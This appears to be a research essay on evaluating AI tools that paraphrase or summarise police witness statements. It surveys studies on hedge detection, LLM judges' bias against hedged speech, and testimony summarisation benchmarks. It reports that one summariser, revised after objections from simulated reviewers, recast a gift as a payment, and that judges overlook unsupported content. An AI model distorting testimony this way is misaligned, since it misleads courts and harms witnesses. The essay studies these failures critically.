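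Paige and colleagues studied 63 spoken retellings of a Road Runner cartoon, which are closer to testimony than most material in this field. More than a quarter of the lines contained a hedge. The researchers scored each program's ability to find hedges with F1, which combines the share of real hedges it found with the share of its detections that were correct. GPT-4o scored 0.54 at best without examples and 0.71 with three. BERT, a much smaller and older model that they had trained on the retellings, scored 0.91. GPT-4o's most common false alarm was counting "uh" as a hedge. Current models would probably do better, but they need the same test on police interviews before anyone relies on them.

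The human coding also had errors, even though two people had agreed almost perfectly on which words were hedges (κ = 0.985, where 1 is perfect agreement). When the researchers examined 100 apparent mistakes by BERT, 34 were mistakes in the human coding.

Classifiers score how certain a whole sentence sounds. In an example from Belem and colleagues, a classifier failed to detect the change when a heart that "appears top normal in size" became one that "is a normal size". Another classifier gave the second of two sentences a much higher certainty score, although both said "likely" and they differed mainly in vocabulary.

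A classifier trained on more examples can do well on similar text. In *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?*, Tao, Yeh and colleagues (2025) trained a small model that turns a sentence into a confidence score from 0 to 100 and costs almost nothing to run. Its mean squared error against human ratings was 51, compared with 183 for GPT-5, which means typical errors of about 7 and 14 points.

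These results may not carry over to witness statements. The sentences tested were language models' answers to factual questions, and only 64 of the 1,622 in the final test were in the high-confidence group, whereas most sentences in a witness statement are plain assertions. Tao and colleagues also discarded human ratings that were far from the average of raters they considered reliable, which left 12,762 of 50,000. This removed careless answers, but probably also some honest disagreement.

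Language models can judge certainty without special training, but they miss some errors. The best judge in *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* (2025) had a balanced accuracy of 84%, the average of its accuracy on faithful summaries and on unfaithful ones. It tended to overlook unsupported content, and combining several judges did no better than using it alone. A police force that relied on such a judge would probably underestimate how often its paraphrasing tool makes errors.

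Models may also fail to distinguish finely between hedges. Liu and Cohan (2026), in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, examined how 13 models used hedges in their own answers to 11 sets of questions. They ranked each model's hedges by how consistent its answers were when it used them. For Qwen3-32B, the rankings from different sets of questions correlated at 0.88, but at only 0.27 once the researchers excluded answers without a hedge. So the model distinguished hedged answers from unhedged ones much more reliably than one hedge from another. Reading someone else's hedges is a different task, but a test of an LLM judge should include swaps such as "probably" for "possibly" as well as deletions.

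Semantic-role labelling software can detect changes in agency by identifying who did something and what they did it to. It should flag a change from "the bag fell" to "he dropped his bag", but not a rewording of "he dropped his bag" as "the bag was dropped by him". It cannot determine whether he dropped it on purpose. Transitivity coding covers more of the event, including whether one person acted on another and whether they meant to. People can do this coding from the recording, and a bilingual coder could mark the Spanish "se me cayó" as an accident. In a test on police records, it may be enough to check who caused the event, whether the speaker said it was intentional, and whether the paraphrase changed either answer.

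Coding a source means recording who is answerable for each claim, as Byrman and Byrman did with Swedish reports. Paige and colleagues mention two collections of annotated text, FactBank and the Modal Dependency corpus, that record what each person in a text believes. A program trained on these might detect that a paraphrase had dropped "a woman told me". To find a question that the record omits, coders also need the interview. They could mark each spoken claim as volunteered, an answer to an open question, agreement with a suggestion, or something the speaker heard from another person.

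### Doubt, politeness and disagreement between raters

A paraphrase can drop a hedge without changing how sure the speaker sounds, because people also hedge to be polite or to invite a reply. *Receptiveness, Not Sycophancy* (2026) treats hedging as a good quality in an argument and scores phrases such as "I think" as signs of openness to another view. In Paige and colleagues' retellings, "just" in "he just hits the ground" could mean "only" or could soften the claim. Coders should therefore record separately whether a hedge disappeared and whether the claim became firmer. If they can't decide, even after listening, they should say so.

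Even people who have studied certainty often disagree about whether two sentences express the same amount of it. Three members of Belem's team coded 150 pairs of scientific sentences. They agreed fairly well on pairs that a model had edited to be more or less certain (κ of about 0.74), but poorly on pairs meant to be equal (about 0.22). A majority vote would treat a two-to-one split the same as a unanimous verdict, so published results should include every coder's answer and separate the changes that nearly everyone sees from those that only one coder sees.

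### Judges that mark down hedged speech

An LLM judge could share the bias of the model it is checking. If both are biased toward confident wording, the judge may approve a paraphrase that leaves out the speaker's "I think".

There is good evidence of this preference in a different setting, simulated interviews for software jobs. In *I Think, Therefore I Am Under-Qualified?*, Kharchenko, Roosta and colleagues (2025) had seven language models score interviews in which each question had a hedged answer and a confident answer with the same content. On a five-point scale, the hedged answers averaged 2.61 and the confident ones 3.28, so the hedged scores were about 20% lower. The abstract's figure of 25.6% seems to come from dividing the difference by the lower score instead of the higher one. Llama 70B praised the clarity of the answers in eight of 11 confident interviews and none of 11 hedged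 ones.

An employer might reasonably take "I think" to mean that a candidate knows less, so some of this difference may not be bias. *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024) used a stricter test, in which language models were given a reference answer and only had to judge whether another answer was correct. Llama-3-8B accepted 95.0% of one set of correct answers in their original form, but 47.8% after the researchers added expressions of uncertainty. For the larger Llama-3-70B, the rate fell only from 94.8% to 91.8%. Human judges did not show this bias.

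Both experiments used written answers and models that are now old. In the hiring study, Llama 70B treated hedged answers less fairly than any other model, including a smaller Llama, so a larger model is not always fairer. Both experiments also asked about quality or correctness, while Belem and colleagues asked their judge which of two texts sounds more certain. Neither experiment shows that models answer this narrower question badly. Someone testing a police tool should ask it too, because asking which statement is better encourages the judge to favor confident wording.

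Using an AI judge from a different developer is sensible but may not be enough, since all seven models in the hiring study favored the confident answers. A better precaution is to mix in pairs that people have already coded, including some where the paraphrase dropped a hedge and some where it didn't, and report how often the AI judge gets each kind wrong. People should still check every change to a disputed claim.

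### What testimony benchmarks measure

*Controlled Attribute-Specific Summarization of Interrogative Dialogues* (Bhardwaj, Arora and Akhtar, 2026) presents a benchmark for summarising testimony. It contains 376 question-and-answer testimonies about 149 events, such as thefts and murders. The testimonies come from a research dataset on deception, not from police files, and some of the events resemble film plots. Annotators wrote three summaries of each testimony, covering the events, the facts and the people. A linguist reviewed the summaries, but the people who gave the testimonies did not.

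The researchers scored summaries with ROUGE, BERTScore (which compares embeddings) and an LLM judge. On summaries of events, the judge gave a system called PLASMA 24.9 out of 100 and the researchers' own system, CASPER, 86.1. Their BERTScores were 85.7 and 88.3, so BERTScore hardly distinguished very poor summaries from good ones.

The judge model plays a police officer, an inspector and a senior inspector in turn, and rates each summary for coverage, consistency, clarity, relevance and completeness. CASPER probably has an advantage in these scores because it uses verdicts from the same kind of review to revise its summaries. In one human-written summary, a passenger agrees to pay a taxi driver extra, then notices that the driver's watch is broken and offers him his own. CASPER's revised summary says that the driver's request for extra money prompted the passenger to offer his watch "in exchange".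 It presented the gift as a payment after the three simulated reviewers had objected to mentions of the passenger's kindness.

Bhardwaj and colleagues also looked for specific errors in a sample of 120, including invented causes, confusion about who did what, and "omission of nuance". They found at least one error in 18% of CASPER's summaries and 34% of GPT-4o's. These categories would cover some changes of agency, but not a lost hedge or wording that came from the question. A faithful summary might also score lower for clarity, because the criteria for that rating include whether the summary avoids ambiguity. If a witness says "I think he pushed him", a good summary should keep that ambiguity.

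The benchmark could be extended fairly easily, since it includes the questions alongside the answers. Annotators could mark the certainty, agency and source of each claim in the existing testimonies. Other researchers could repeat this work, though it would not replace a test on police recordings.

### Asking speakers and readers

Coders judge what the speaker's words commit them to, and the speaker can say whether the coders are right. Soon after the interview, and before showing the witness any rewrite, a researcher could ask how sure the witness is about each important claim, because someone who has already read "he pushed him" may just agree with it. The question might make the witness think again, so the answer should not override the recording.

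Earlier experiments suggest that such ratings are informative. Paige and colleagues describe one in which people expressed more doubt about trivia questions when they felt they did not know the answer, and a later multiple-choice test showed that this feeling was accurate. In another, listeners rated phrases such as "I think it was a mug" as less certain, and their ratings were related to how uncertain the speakers had been. Hedges can therefore carry information about what a person knows, even if some are only polite.

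Experiments with readers test whether a change affects how people judge the speaker. Court research on this began with real testimony. *Power of Language* (Conley, O'Barr and Lind, 1978) drew on more than 150 hours of recordings, covering every criminal trial in one North Carolina court in the summer of 1974. This work led to a distinction between "powerful" speech and "powerless" speech, which has more hedges and hesitations. Later researchers have generally found that people judge speakers who use the powerless style less favourably.

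In a simulated trial, *The Effects of Hedges and Hesitations On Impression Formation* (1987) found that speakers who used few hedges and hesitations seemed the most authoritative and attractive. The two features also affected judgements of guilt. Another experiment, *The Effects of Powerful and Powerless Speech Styles and Speaker Expertise*, found that the effect of hedges on authoritativeness depended on how expert the speaker was. But in *How authority affects social evaluations of negotiation words*, hedges made speakers seem less knowledgeable whatever their level of authority, and words meant to strengthen a claim did not make them seem more knowledgeable. Removing "I think" may therefore make a witness seem more knowledgeable than adding "definitely" would.

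A rewrite that removes hedges could make an honest witness seem more credible while committing them to more than they said. A lawyer could then question them about certainty they never expressed. Credibility ratings therefore can't measure faithfulness. Researchers should instead ask participants how sure the witness was, who caused the event and whether the witness raised the subject unprompted, then compare the answers of people who heard the recording with those of people who read the rewrite.

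An experiment on lost hedges should use many speakers instead of one. *Eyewitness testimony by individuals who stammer* has a suitable design. The researchers showed 150 mock jurors one video each, from a set of 30 witnesses, half of whom stammered, and published their hypotheses and planned analyses in advance. They calculated that they needed 126 people to have an 80% chance of detecting a medium-to-large effect. One missing "I think" in a page of testimony would probably have a smaller effect, so the experiment would need considerably more readers.
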